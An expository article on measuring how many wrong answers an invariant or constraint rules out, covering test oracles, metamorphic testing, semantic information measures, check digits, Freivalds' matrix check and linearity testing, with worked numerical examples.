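# Measuring how many wrong answers an invariant rules out

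## What an invariant is and what it means to rule out wrong answers

An invariant, or constraint, is a condition that every correct answer to a task satisfies and that a person can check without knowing the correct answer. For example, a sorted list must contain as many numbers as the original list, and the shortest road between two towns cannot be shorter than the straight line between them.

An answer that breaks an invariant is wrong, but one that satisfies it may be right or wrong. Satisfying the invariant is stronger evidence that an answer is right when fewer wrong answers would also satisfy it. The share of plausible wrong answers that an invariant rules out is its discriminative power. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) uses this term for conditions on the output of computer programs.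 The paper's limiting case is the condition "true", which every program satisfies, correct or not.

### Why check a condition instead of an answer

The practice developed in software testing. A tester runs a program on some input and must then decide whether the output is right. Testers have called the procedure for deciding this a "test oracle" since the computer scientist William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle is trivial for a program that doubles a number, but for a compiler or a large numerical simulation, nobody has the correct output to compare with, and working it out separately may be as hard as writing the program was. This is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the quality of an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer, and they concede that this ideal is unknowable "in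 all but the most trivial cases". Where testers have no automatic check, a person has to read the outputs one by one.

A tester can often partly check a program's output without knowing the correct answer. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell whether that is right, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a correct program must return the same value for 12 and for π − 12. A tester who sees two different values has therefore found a bug. Matching values are much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a program that returns zero for every input also passes this test, as does one that returns −sin(x).

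*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) includes a leap-year function with the same gap. Any year the program reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4, which is easy to check. A program that omits the exception for century years will wrongly report 1900 as a leap year, but it will pass this check because 1900 is divisible by 4.

The oracle problem is harder with AI systems, because the people asking can't produce or confirm some of the answers themselves. When OpenAI shared a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it wrote that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and an unreleased model did most of the work, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI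 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Within two days experts had found a significant error that led to three papers being withdrawn. Researchers in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* estimate that human validation of the whole collection could take years.

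A computer-checked proof covers only what someone has translated into the checker's language. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but a mathematician reading the paper still cannot rely on the computer check to show that the written argument is correct.

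In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider a model whose individual answers nobody can grade. Suppose it puts the chance that Argentina wins the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put the chance that Argentina survives the group stage at 50% or more, since no team can win the cup without surviving the group stage. A person who knows nothing about football can check whether the two forecasts meet this condition.

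### Conditions on one answer and relations between several

"The output has the same length as the input" concerns one answer, while the sine test and the World Cup test each relate two. Testers call an invariant that relates two answers a metamorphic relation. Segura and colleagues use "invariant" only for conditions that hold in each individual run of a program, not for relations between runs, but in the wider sense a metamorphic relation is also an invariant.

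Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂, … the inputs. Someone finds a property P of the inputs and a property Q of the answers such that, whenever P holds of the inputs, Q holds of the true answers, whatever these are. The check is then

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the World Cup case, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no larger than the second". A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. A relation also misses errors that are consistent with each other, which a condition on one answer may catch. For example, forecasts of 5% for the cup and 60% for the group stage satisfy the relation however far both are from the truth.

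Many relations hold only under a precondition. In another example from Segura and colleagues, swapping the start and destination leaves the length of the shortest path unchanged, but only if every link in the network runs both ways and has the same length in each direction. The relation is false in a town with one-way streets, and a tester who applies it there will reject correct programs.

### The rates

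A check can therefore fail in two directions, and each has its own rate. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that still satisfy the invariant. The rejection rate is one minus that, the share of wrong answers that the invariant rules out. Both need a stated set of wrong answers, each with a weight for how often it occurs, and this set with its weights is the error pool:

false-acceptance rate = (weight of the wrong answers in the pool that satisfy the invariant) ÷ (weight of the whole pool).

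The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that a check rejects. For a true invariant, checked exactly, it is zero by definition. It rises above zero when someone states the condition badly, as with the one-way streets, or checks it badly. For example, computers round numbers, so a tester who requires sin(12) and sin(π − 12) to agree to the last digit may reject a correct program.

Conditions on ordinary language are especially hard to state without exceptions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,267 test executions on three language models. In a manual check of 937 violations, only about 60% were real errors, and most of the false alarms came from the limits of metamorphic relations when the answers are text. The other 40% or so is a share of the violations checked, not a false-rejection rate, which would require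 the number of correct answers tested.

The literature uses "sound" in two opposite senses. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Fluri and colleagues call a check sound if every violation is a real bug, which Barr and colleagues would call completeness. A true invariant is always sound in Fluri's sense but hardly ever in Barr's.

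### An example in full: sorting [3, 1, 2]

The task is to sort the list [3, 1, 2], and the candidate answers are all triples of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with repeats allowed. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them. Only [1, 2, 3] is correct, so the other 26 are wrong. Each wrong answer counts equally.

Every candidate has three entries, so all 26 wrong answers satisfy "same length as the input". Ten triples are in ascending order if repeats are allowed: [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2], [1, 1, 3], [1, 2, 2], [1, 2, 3], [1, 3, 3], [2, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3], [2, 3, 3] and [3, 3, 3]. Nine of these are wrong. "Same sum as the input" means a sum of 6, which holds for the six orderings of 1, 2, 3 and for [2, 2, 2], so six wrong answers satisfy it. "Same elements as the input" rules out [2, 2, 2] and leaves the other five wrong answers.

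| Invariant | Wrong answers accepted, of 26 | False-acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 26 | 100% | 0% |
| Ascending order | 9 | 35% | 65% |
| Same sum | 6 | 23% | 77% |
| Same elements | 5 | 19% | 81% |
| Ascending order and same sum | 1 | 4% | 96% |
| Ascending order and same elements | 0 | 0% | 100% |

(Information theory expresses such counts in bits.)

Combining invariants helps only to the extent that they catch different errors. "Same sum" and "same elements" are the two best single conditions in the table, but together they still accept five wrong answers, because any list with the same elements also has the same sum. Ascending order rules out fewer wrong answers than either, but combining it with "same elements" leaves only the correct answer, because those two conditions fully define sorting.

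A check tested on only one input can look better than it is. For the input [3, 1, 2], the single condition "strictly ascending", which allows no repeats, rejects all 26 wrong answers and accepts the correct one, [1, 2, 3]. But it is not an invariant of sorting, because it rejects correct answers that contain repeats, such as [1, 2, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2]. Only six of the 27 possible inputs have three different numbers, so the strict check would reject the correct answer on the other 21, a false-rejection rate of 78%.

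### The same invariant against other errors

Weighting all 26 wrong answers equally was convenient, but real sorting programs do not fail by picking triples at random. If a bug makes a program return its input unchanged, the only wrong answer is [3, 1, 2]. The false-acceptance rate of "same elements" then rises from 19% to 100%, while that of ascending order falls from 35% to zero. If the bug instead fills the list with copies of its smallest number, the output is [1, 1, 1], which ascending order accepts and "same elements" rejects.

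Mixed pools lie in between. Suppose a fraction w of the wrong answers are the untouched input and the rest are spread evenly over the 26 triples. The false-acceptance rate is then w + (1 − w) × 5/26 for "same elements" and (1 − w) × 9/26 for ascending order. These are equal at w = 2/15, so ascending order is the better check if more than about 13% of the wrong answers are the untouched input, even though it is clearly the worse one in the table. A rejection rate therefore has a definite meaning only for a given invariant and error pool.

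The effect is large in practice too. Endres and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each of 164 Python problems and kept those that failed the tests. These are natural errors, made when the model was asked to solve the problem correctly. They then asked it for 200 more solutions per problem with a deliberate mistake in each, which gave them seeded errors. Conditions that check only the output's type, for instance that it is a whole number, rejected an average of 14% of the natural errors but 27% of the natural and seeded errors combined. Adding the seeded errors nearly doubled the figure, even though the invariants and tasks were the same.

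The pool in that experiment consists of whole programs, whereas the sorting example counted single answers. A program counts as rejected if the condition fails on at least one test input. Adding test inputs can help a weak condition reject more wrong programs, but not those whose wrong outputs always satisfy it. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged passes the "same elements" condition on every list.

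### The missing wrong answers

To compute a false-acceptance rate, you need answers you know are wrong. In the sorting example, the correct answer was obvious from the start, so the wrong ones were easy to identify. Endres and colleagues could identify wrong programs because their benchmark has a reference solution for every problem and an average of 775 tests per problem. People most want invariants for problems that have neither a reference solution nor tests, where they cannot tell wrong answers from right ones and so cannot compute the rate.

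Without an answer key, one can count how often answers violate an invariant, but not the rejection rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the invariant rules out. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Swapping the roles of White and Black should leave the score for the player to move unchanged, but it changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting boards without pawns should also leave the score unchanged, but it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions. These figures don't show that the rotation test is fifty times as discriminating, because the two tests used different positions and the percentages are shares of all positions tested, including an unknown number that the engine scored correctly. The low figure for colour-swapping could mean that the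 engine seldom errs on such positions or that its wrong scores mostly stay the same after the swap.

Software researchers often don't measure how many wrong answers an oracle rules out, even where they could. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. Researchers in 52 of the studies judged the oracle by comparing it with a known one, while researchers in only 13 checked whether it catches deliberately inserted errors. Thirty-eight studies reported oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, and 11 reported oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour, though these counts may not reflect how often the problems occur. Mughal and Bilal say their findings point to measuring an oracle's strength as the open problem.

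Four kinds of evidence make up for the lack of known wrong answers. Counting and proof cover all possible wrong answers, as in the sorting table, so nobody has to collect any. Testers can deliberately put errors into a correct program or answer, creating "mutants", and count how many the invariant catches. Researchers can collect the mistakes that language models naturally make on tasks with known answers, measure what share the invariant catches, and check whether that rate carries over to tasks without known answers. They can also train a model on a constraint, or use the constraint to choose among its answers, and see whether more of the answers are correct.

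## Counting the answers a constraint allows

Every wrong triple counted equally in the sorting table. Philosophers developed this kind of count between the 1930s and the 1950s to measure how much information a statement contains.

### Content and information

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) argues that a theory is more informative the more it rules out. "The train leaves at 9:05" is more informative than "the train leaves in the morning" because many more observations would contradict it. Popper compares theories by inclusion. One theory is more falsifiable than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. In the sorting example, "same elements" is stronger than "same sum" in this sense. But ascending order and "same elements" each rule out lists that the other allows, so inclusion cannot rank them.

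Counting can. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, start from a complete list of the ways the world could be. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possible descriptions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. Let m be the share of the possibilities that a statement allows, with every possibility weighted equally for now. The two measures are

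content = 1 − m

information = −log₂ m, in bits.

"The first person is male and young, and the second is female and young" allows 4 of the 64 results. Its content is 60/64, or 94%, and its information is 4 bits, one for each time it halves the possibilities.

Content is almost the same as the rejection rate, except that m includes the correct answer, which the false-acceptance rate leaves out. If exactly one of N possible answers is correct, an invariant's false-acceptance rate is (mN − 1) ÷ (N − 1). Ascending order allows 10 of the 27 triples, or 37%, and 9 of the 26 wrong ones, or 35%. The difference is negligible when N is large.

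Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because neither satisfied all their intuitions about amounts of information. Suppose someone learns that the first person is male, and then that the same person is young. Each fact halves the remaining possibilities, so each adds one bit, but the first adds 1/2 to the content and the second only 1/4. Bits add up when two conditions are independent in this way, but two conditions together can also give more bits than the sum of what each gives alone, which looks odd. In the sorting example, ascending order gives 1.4 bits and "same elements" gives 2.2, but together they give 4.8 because they leave only one triple out of 27. The content of a combination, by contrast, is at most the sum of the contents of its parts.

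The two measures also weight the last few wrong answers differently. If a series of messages rules out the 64 census results one at a time, each message adds 1/64 to the content. In bits, the first message adds 0.02, and the message that rules out one of the last two results adds 1. Bits are more useful for choosing a check when rejection rates are high, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of content but removes nine out of ten of the wrong answers that were still getting through.

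### Why a contradiction scores highest

A statement that contradicts itself allows nothing, so m is zero, its content is 1 and its information is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that such a statement "is too informative to be true". Their measures describe how much a statement asserts, whether or not it is right. Popper's scale likewise runs from 0 for a statement that is true whatever happens to 1 for a contradiction.

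Other philosophers have found the result hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a reply by Luciano Floridi, who counts only true statements as information. He scores a statement by 1 − θ², where θ is its distance from an exact description of the situation. θ runs from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a tautology, so both extremes score zero. But the encyclopedia also gives an example of a useful false statement. If 200 guests will attend an event, a caterer learns more from "201 guests will come" than from "between 100 and 200 will come", though only the second is true.

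An invariant must be true of every correct answer, so a contradiction does not qualify, because it rejects the right answers along with the wrong ones. The caterer's case has a practical counterpart in the "strictly ascending" check, which scored higher than any true single condition because it is false for some correct answers. A high count therefore means little until the false-rejection rate is confirmed to be zero, and counting the allowed answers cannot confirm that.

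### Three constraints side by side

*Partial Or Complete, That Is The Question*, by Ning, He and colleagues (2019), considers three structural constraints that are common in machine learning.

In the first, someone ranks ten items by comparing them in pairs. Each of the 45 pairs has two possible results, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible sets of results. The constraint is transitivity, meaning that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Only the 10! sets that correspond to a ranking satisfy it.

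The second constraint is that when four agents each receive one of ten tasks, no two may receive the same task. This reduces the number of possible assignments from 10⁴ to 10 × 9 × 8 × 7.

The third comes from programs that mark phrases in a sentence. The program tags each word as the beginning of a phrase, inside a phrase or outside any phrase, and "inside" may not directly follow "outside". The number of valid sequences for n words is three times the number for n − 1 words, minus the number for n − 2 words. The subtracted sequences are those that would end with "inside" directly after "outside". The counts are 3, 8, 21 and 55 for one to four words, and 17,711 for ten.

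| Constraint | Possible answers | Allowed | Share rejected | Bits removed | Share of bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking is transitive | 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | 99.99999% | 23.2 of 45 | 52% |
| No shared tasks | 10,000 | 5,040 | 49.6% | 1.0 of 13.3 | 7% |
| No "inside" after "outside" | 59,049 | 17,711 | 70.0% | 1.7 of 15.8 | 11% |

The last column divides the bits removed by the bits needed to specify an answer without the constraint. This is useful because the share of answers rejected depends heavily on the size of the problem. With three items instead of ten, transitivity allows six of the eight possible sets of comparisons and rejects only 25%. The tagging rule rejects 70% of tag sequences for ten-word sentences and 92% for twenty-word sentences. The share of bits removed is much steadier, at 11% for ten words and about 12% for very long sentences.

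Small changes in how a rule is stated also matter. A phrase cannot start in the middle, so the first word of a sentence should not have the tag "inside" either. Adding this requirement cuts the number of valid sequences from 17,711 to 10,946.

### How much each part reveals about the rest

Ning and colleagues wanted to know how to spend a fixed budget for labelling training data, not to measure rejection rates. The choice was between complete labels for a few examples and partial labels for many. If the parts of an answer constrain each other, the last labels in each example are partly redundant, and the money may be better spent on labelling other examples.

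To make this precise, they take a structure with d parts and a set of labels for each part. C is the set of complete labellings that the constraint allows. An annotator correctly labels k parts, chosen at random, and f is the number of structures in C that are still possible. The information gained so far is

I_k = log₂ |C| − average of log₂ f.

It starts at I₀ = 0 and ends at I_d = log₂ |C|, when only one structure remains.

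I_k is also the mutual information between the structure and the partial labels, which is the average amount by which the labels reduce uncertainty about the structure. If every structure in C is equally likely, the uncertainty before labelling is log₂ |C|. After labelling, the f structures that remain are equally likely too, so the uncertainty is log₂ f. I_k is therefore log₂ |C| minus the average of log₂ f.

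With no constraint, each label adds the same amount to I_k, which rises in a straight line. If all the parts must carry the same label, the first label determines the rest, so they add nothing. Most constraints lie between these extremes, and the value of each new label, I_k − I_(k−1), falls as more of the structure is labeled. Ning and colleagues suggest measuring a constraint's strength by how steeply this value falls. On their plot, the ranking constraint is the steepest, followed by the assignment constraint and then the tagging constraint. The order in the table is different, with the tagging constraint scoring higher than the assignment constraint on both the share rejected and the share of bits.

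The values of the first and last labels follow from the definition. For the ranking, the first comparison provides 1 bit. The last adds information only if its two items are neighbours in the ranking, because otherwise the other 44 comparisons already determine the result. Nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so the last comparison provides 0.2 bits on average. For the assignment, the first label identifies one of ten tasks and provides 3.32 bits, while the last identifies one of the seven that remain and provides 2.81. For the tags, the first and last labels provide about 1.55 and 1.28 bits.

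From the first label to the last, the value falls by 0.80 bits for the ranking, 0.51 for the assignment and 0.27 for the tags, which is the order Ning and colleagues give. But the order depends on how the fall is measured. The average fall per additional label is 0.17 bits for the assignment, 0.03 for the tags and 0.02 for the ranking, which comes last because it has so many parts. As a share of the first label's value, the falls are 80% for the ranking, 18% for the tags and 15% for the assignment.

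A more basic problem with using the slope to measure discriminative power is that it measures how far the parts of an answer depend on one another, and a constraint can reject many answers without creating any such dependence. In the tagging task, suppose the rule were instead "never use the tag 'inside'". This rule allows 1,024 of the 59,049 sequences, so it rejects 98% of them and removes 5.8 bits, far more than the original rule. But each word is now a free choice between two tags, so each label is worth exactly one bit and the slope is zero.

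For its original purpose the measure has some support. Ning and colleagues trained systems on three language tasks that resemble the three structures: ordering events in time, assigning roles to the parts of a sentence, and marking phrases. They averaged the results over 50 runs. Partial labelling did better than complete labelling at every budget too small to label everything, though the gains were small, and they were largest for the ordering task and smallest for phrases, as the slopes suggested. Three tasks can come out in only six orders, so the match is weak evidence by itself. It helps that role assignment gained much more on verbs with over six arguments, where the no-sharing rule ties more parts together. (A later measure, PABI, extends the approach to other kinds of training signal.)

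### When the possible answers are infinite

These examples all have a finite list of possible answers, but many tasks do not. The shortest road between two towns 100 km apart in a straight line cannot be shorter than 100 km. If the possible answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 km, this bound rejects 10% of them, and if they are spread evenly from 0 to 200 km, it rejects 50%. The bound does not determine where the range should end. Popper noticed the same difficulty with statements such as "all adult men are more than two feet high", and concluded that any scale on which all statements can be compared must contain an arbitrary element from outside logic.

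Equalities have the opposite problem, since they look almost perfect under any count. Suppose a program reports values between −1 and 1 to four decimal places, and its answers are checked against the relation sin(x) = sin(π − x). Each answer can take 20,001 values, and only one value of the second answer satisfies the relation for any given first answer, so the relation rejects 99.995% of pairs. With two decimal places it rejects 99.5%. With unlimited precision it would reject all but a vanishing share, and the information would be infinite.

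Popper considered three ways to compare infinite sets of forbidden observations. Counting their members fails because all theories forbid equally many by that standard. Inclusion works only when one set contains the other, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The third way is to compare their dimension, the sense in which a cube is larger than a line although both contain infinitely many points.

A different notion of dimension has since proved useful for software that runs without stopping, such as the controller of a lift. Engineers can generate a controller automatically from a specification, but sometimes no controller can satisfy the specification unless they also assume something about its surroundings, such as that someone will press a button now and then. They want the weakest assumption that makes a controller possible. In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and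 György (2018) propose a measure of weakness for a restricted kind of temporal logic. Temporal logic is a language for stating what must hold always, at the next step, or again and again.

A behaviour here is an endless sequence of steps, and at each step every variable is true or false. Three variables a, b and c have eight combinations per step. "Always a and b" allows two of the eight, and "always c" allows four. Neither condition implies the other. After n steps the first allows (2/8)ⁿ of all sequences and the second (4/8)ⁿ. Both shares shrink towards zero, so the two conditions have the same content in the limit.

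The growth rates still differ. The first condition allows 2ⁿ beginnings of length n, the second 4ⁿ, and no condition at all allows 8ⁿ. Taking logarithms to base 8 gives rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For conditions of this kind, the rate equals the Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size that mathematicians use for fractals. It is also one minus the share of bits removed, which is why that column in the table settles down as sentences get longer. (For conditions such as "eventually a holds for ever", which any beginning can still satisfy, the dimension counts only the growth after the behaviour has settled down.)

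Cavezza and colleagues show that a condition never has a higher dimension than one it implies. The two dimensions can be equal, though, even when the first condition is strictly stronger. For example, "The lift is always stopped" allows a single behaviour. "Once the lift stops, it stays stopped" also allows the lift to run for any length of time first, which gives n + 1 possible beginnings of length n. That number does not grow exponentially, so both conditions have dimension zero. For conditions that relate each step to the next, the dimensions of a strictly stronger and a weaker condition cannot be equal if the weaker one always lets the system get back to a point where all its original options are open. The second lift condition does not meet this requirement, because a stopped lift can never restart.

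Conditions of the form "this happens infinitely often" tie for another reason. Whatever a finite record of a lift shows, someone could still press the first-floor button infinitely often afterwards. The dimension is therefore 1, the same as for no condition at all. This is right for a tester, because no finite test can show that such a condition is violated. To rank these conditions, Cavezza and colleagues add a second number, the dimension of the behaviours that the condition excludes. In their lift example, the second number is 0.695 for "button 1 infinitely often" and 0.5975 for "button 2 or button 3 infinitely often". The latter condition is therefore weaker, which seems reasonable because it can be met in more ways.

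Cavezza and colleagues then compared candidate assumptions for a protocol that lets devices share a connection. With two devices, implication ranked 64% of the 36 pairs of assumptions, and the new measure gave different scores to the two assumptions in 89%. With four devices and 136 pairs, the figures were 69% and 79%. Different scores are easy to produce, however, and where neither assumption implies the other, they have mainly intuition to check the ranking against.

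### The weight of absurd answers

The main objection to all of these counts is that they consist mostly of answers nobody would give. Nearly all of the 35 trillion sets of comparisons contain a cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. A ranked list can't contain a cycle, so transitivity can't rule out any wrong answer given as a ranked list.

Someone who compares the items pair by pair might get one comparison wrong. If the two items are neighbours in the true ranking, the result is another valid ranking and the error goes undetected. Otherwise, the error creates a cycle, which violates transitivity. Transitivity therefore catches 36 of the 45 possible errors, or 80%, compared with 99.99999% under the uniform count. A single agent with the wrong task breaks the no-sharing rule in three cases out of nine, or 33%, compared with 49.6% in the table. A single wrong tag breaks the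 tagging rule about 25% of the time, averaged over all valid sequences, compared with 70% under the uniform count. The assignment rule therefore catches more single errors than the tagging rule, though it rules out fewer answers under the uniform count.

The sine relation performs even worse. It rejects 99.995% of pairs of numbers but accepts every answer from a program that always returns zero.

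Carnap and Bar-Hillel called equal weights "unacceptable as a final method" for reasoning about the future. If every census result is equally likely, learning that the first two people are male does not make the third any more likely to be male. They also studied a weighting that favours populations whose members are alike. The information in a statement depends on the weights, just as a rejection rate depends on the error pool. Under equal weights, "the first two people are male" has a probability of 25% and carries 2 bits. Under the other weighting, it has a probability of 30% and carries 1.7 bits.

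Equal weights have the advantage of needing no error data, so an engineer can compare two constraints before anyone has attempted the task, and for problems whose answers nobody knows. If one constraint implies another, as "same elements" implies "same sum", it rejects at least as many wrong answers in any pool, however those answers are weighted.

A count can also put an upper bound on the real false-acceptance rate. If no wrong answer is more than c times as common in practice as it would be under equal weights, the real rate is at most c times the counted one. For transitivity the counted rate is about one in ten million, so even if some wrong answers are a million times as common as equal weights imply, the constraint accepts at most about 10% of errors. Single slips far exceed that factor of a million, because all the errors fall on 45 of the 35 trillion answers. The no-sharing rule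 accepts half of all answers, so the bound guarantees nothing once some wrong answers are twice as common as equal weights imply.

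## Checks whose false-acceptance rate can be proved

For a few checks, mathematicians can work out exactly which wrong answers get through, or limit how often any wrong answer does.

### Casting out nines

Casting out nines, which the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around 950, is a check on hand arithmetic. It adds up the digits of each number and repeats until one digit remains. For 37 × 48 = 1776, 37 gives 10 and then 1, and 48 gives 12 and then 3, so the product should give 1 × 3 = 3. The claimed product, 1776, gives 21 and then 3, so it passes.

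The method works because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. A wrong product passes only if it differs from 1776 by a multiple of 9. This is true of 999 of the 8,999 wrong four-digit answers, or about one in nine.

A common slip, though, is to write two digits in the wrong order, which leaves the digit sum unchanged. So 1767 passes, as does every other rearrangement of 1776. If the error pool contains only swapped digits, the false-acceptance rate is 100%.

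The same check with 11 in place of 9 catches this slip. The remainder on division by 11 comes from alternately adding and subtracting the digits, starting from the right. 37 gives 7 − 3 = 4 and 48 gives 8 − 4 = 4. The product of these remainders, 16, gives 6 − 1 = 5, and so does 1776, since 6 − 7 + 7 − 1 = 5. But 1767 gives 7 − 6 + 7 − 1 = 7, so it fails. Swapping two different adjacent digits a and b changes a number by 9 × (a − b) times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 11, so the check catches every such swap.

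A wrong answer that passes both checks must differ from the right one by a multiple of 99. Only 90 of the 8,999 wrong answers do, or 1%. Some of these are ordinary slips. For example, 1677 passes both checks because swapping digits two places apart changes the number by a multiple of 99.

### Check digits

The designer of an identification number can create an invariant by adding a digit. Most credit card numbers end in a digit that follows a rule Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised in 1954. To check a number, you double every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For example, 1776 is valid because 6 + 5 + 7 + 2 = 20.

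Luhn's rule catches every single wrong digit. Doubling a digit, then subtracting 9 if the result is above 9, turns the ten digits into ten different digits, so one wrong digit always changes the total by between 1 and 9. A swap of neighbouring digits gets through only if the two digits are 0 and 9. The rule also misses some errors in repeated digits (22 typed as 55, 33 as 66, 44 as 77, and the reverse). It misses every swap of digits two places apart, because it doubles either both digits or neither.

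The table gives false-acceptance rates for the three checks, counting all pairs of different digits equally.

| Error | Nines | Elevens | Luhn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other four-digit number instead of 1776 | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| One wrong digit | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Two neighbouring digits swapped | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Two digits swapped, two places apart | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row makes the checks look nearly identical. The other rows are more useful, but only if you know how often people make each kind of error. When the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff looked for a better check digit in the 1960s, he compared candidates using Dutch postal data. The code he published in 1969 catches every single-digit error and every swap of adjacent digits.

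### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds published a check whose guarantee does not depend on the kind of error. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. To check that AB = C:

1. Choose a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without computing AB.
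3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two vectors are equal.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, and one round of the check takes three million.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns a matrix C with 55 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), ABr and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check accepts C. With r = (0, 1), ABr is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 55), so the check rejects C. It also rejects C for r = (1, 1) and accepts it for r = (0, 0). The wrong answer therefore passes with probability 1/2.

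A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is d × r_j + s, where s does not depend on r_j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, entry i equals s if r_j = 0 and s + d if r_j = 1. These two values are different, so at most one of them is zero. Since r_j is equally likely to be 0 or 1, C passes with probability at most 1/2.

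A wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k if each round uses a new vector. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million. Drawing the entries of r from the integers 0 to 99 lowers the limit to 1/100 per round, because at most one of the hundred values of r_j makes the entry zero.

Repeating casting out nines doesn't help, because 1767 passes every time. Freivalds' check is itself random, so its limit of 2^−k holds for each wrong product separately, whether the product comes from a bug, a typing error or an attempt to deceive. The false-acceptance rate for any error pool is an average of these probabilities, so it is also at most 2^−k, even if the pool is unknown. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, likewise describes the chance of error in randomised proof checking as "measured over coin tosses made by the verifier". The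 limit requires only that r be independent of C, because someone who knows r in advance can easily construct a wrong C that passes.

Choosing the divisor at random gives the remainder check a similar guarantee. Two four-digit numbers differ by less than 10,000, and no positive number that small has more than five different prime factors. If the checker picks one of the 25 primes below 100 at random and compares remainders, any given wrong answer passes with probability at most 5/25, or 20%. This is higher than the 11% of random errors that casting out nines accepts, but it holds for every wrong answer. The wrong answer 1767 differs from the correct answer, 1776, by 9, so it passes only if the checker picks 3, which has a probability of 4%.

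Freivalds' method is an example of what the computer scientist Manuel Blum called a program checker. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* introduces the idea with matrix multiplication, because the faster algorithms are complicated enough that a program using them may well have bugs. A checker must accept every answer from a program that is always right, and it must reject a wrong answer with very high probability. Accepting one answer doesn't guarantee that the program's other answers are right.

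### The linearity test

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test many of a program's answers at once. In the simplest case, the program computes a function f that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. The function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition is done separately on each bit, modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). There are 2ⁿ linear functions, one for each set of positions in the string, and each returns 1 if its positions contain an odd number of ones.

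The test picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and accepts if the third answer is the sum of the first two. Three is the smallest number of queries that can work, as Moshkovitz (2016) points out in *Lecture 16*, because any two answers on different nonzero strings fit some linear function.

Let δ be the distance from f to the nearest linear function, meaning the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Each round of the test rejects f with probability at least δ. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents a short proof by Bellare and colleagues. For each linear function L, let c_L be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the share on which it disagrees. The largest of these numbers is 1 − 2δ. Fourier analysis provides two facts: the squares of all the c_L add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of their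 cubes). Each cube is at most 1 − 2δ times the corresponding square, so the cubes add up to at most 1 − 2δ. Hence

probability of acceptance ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

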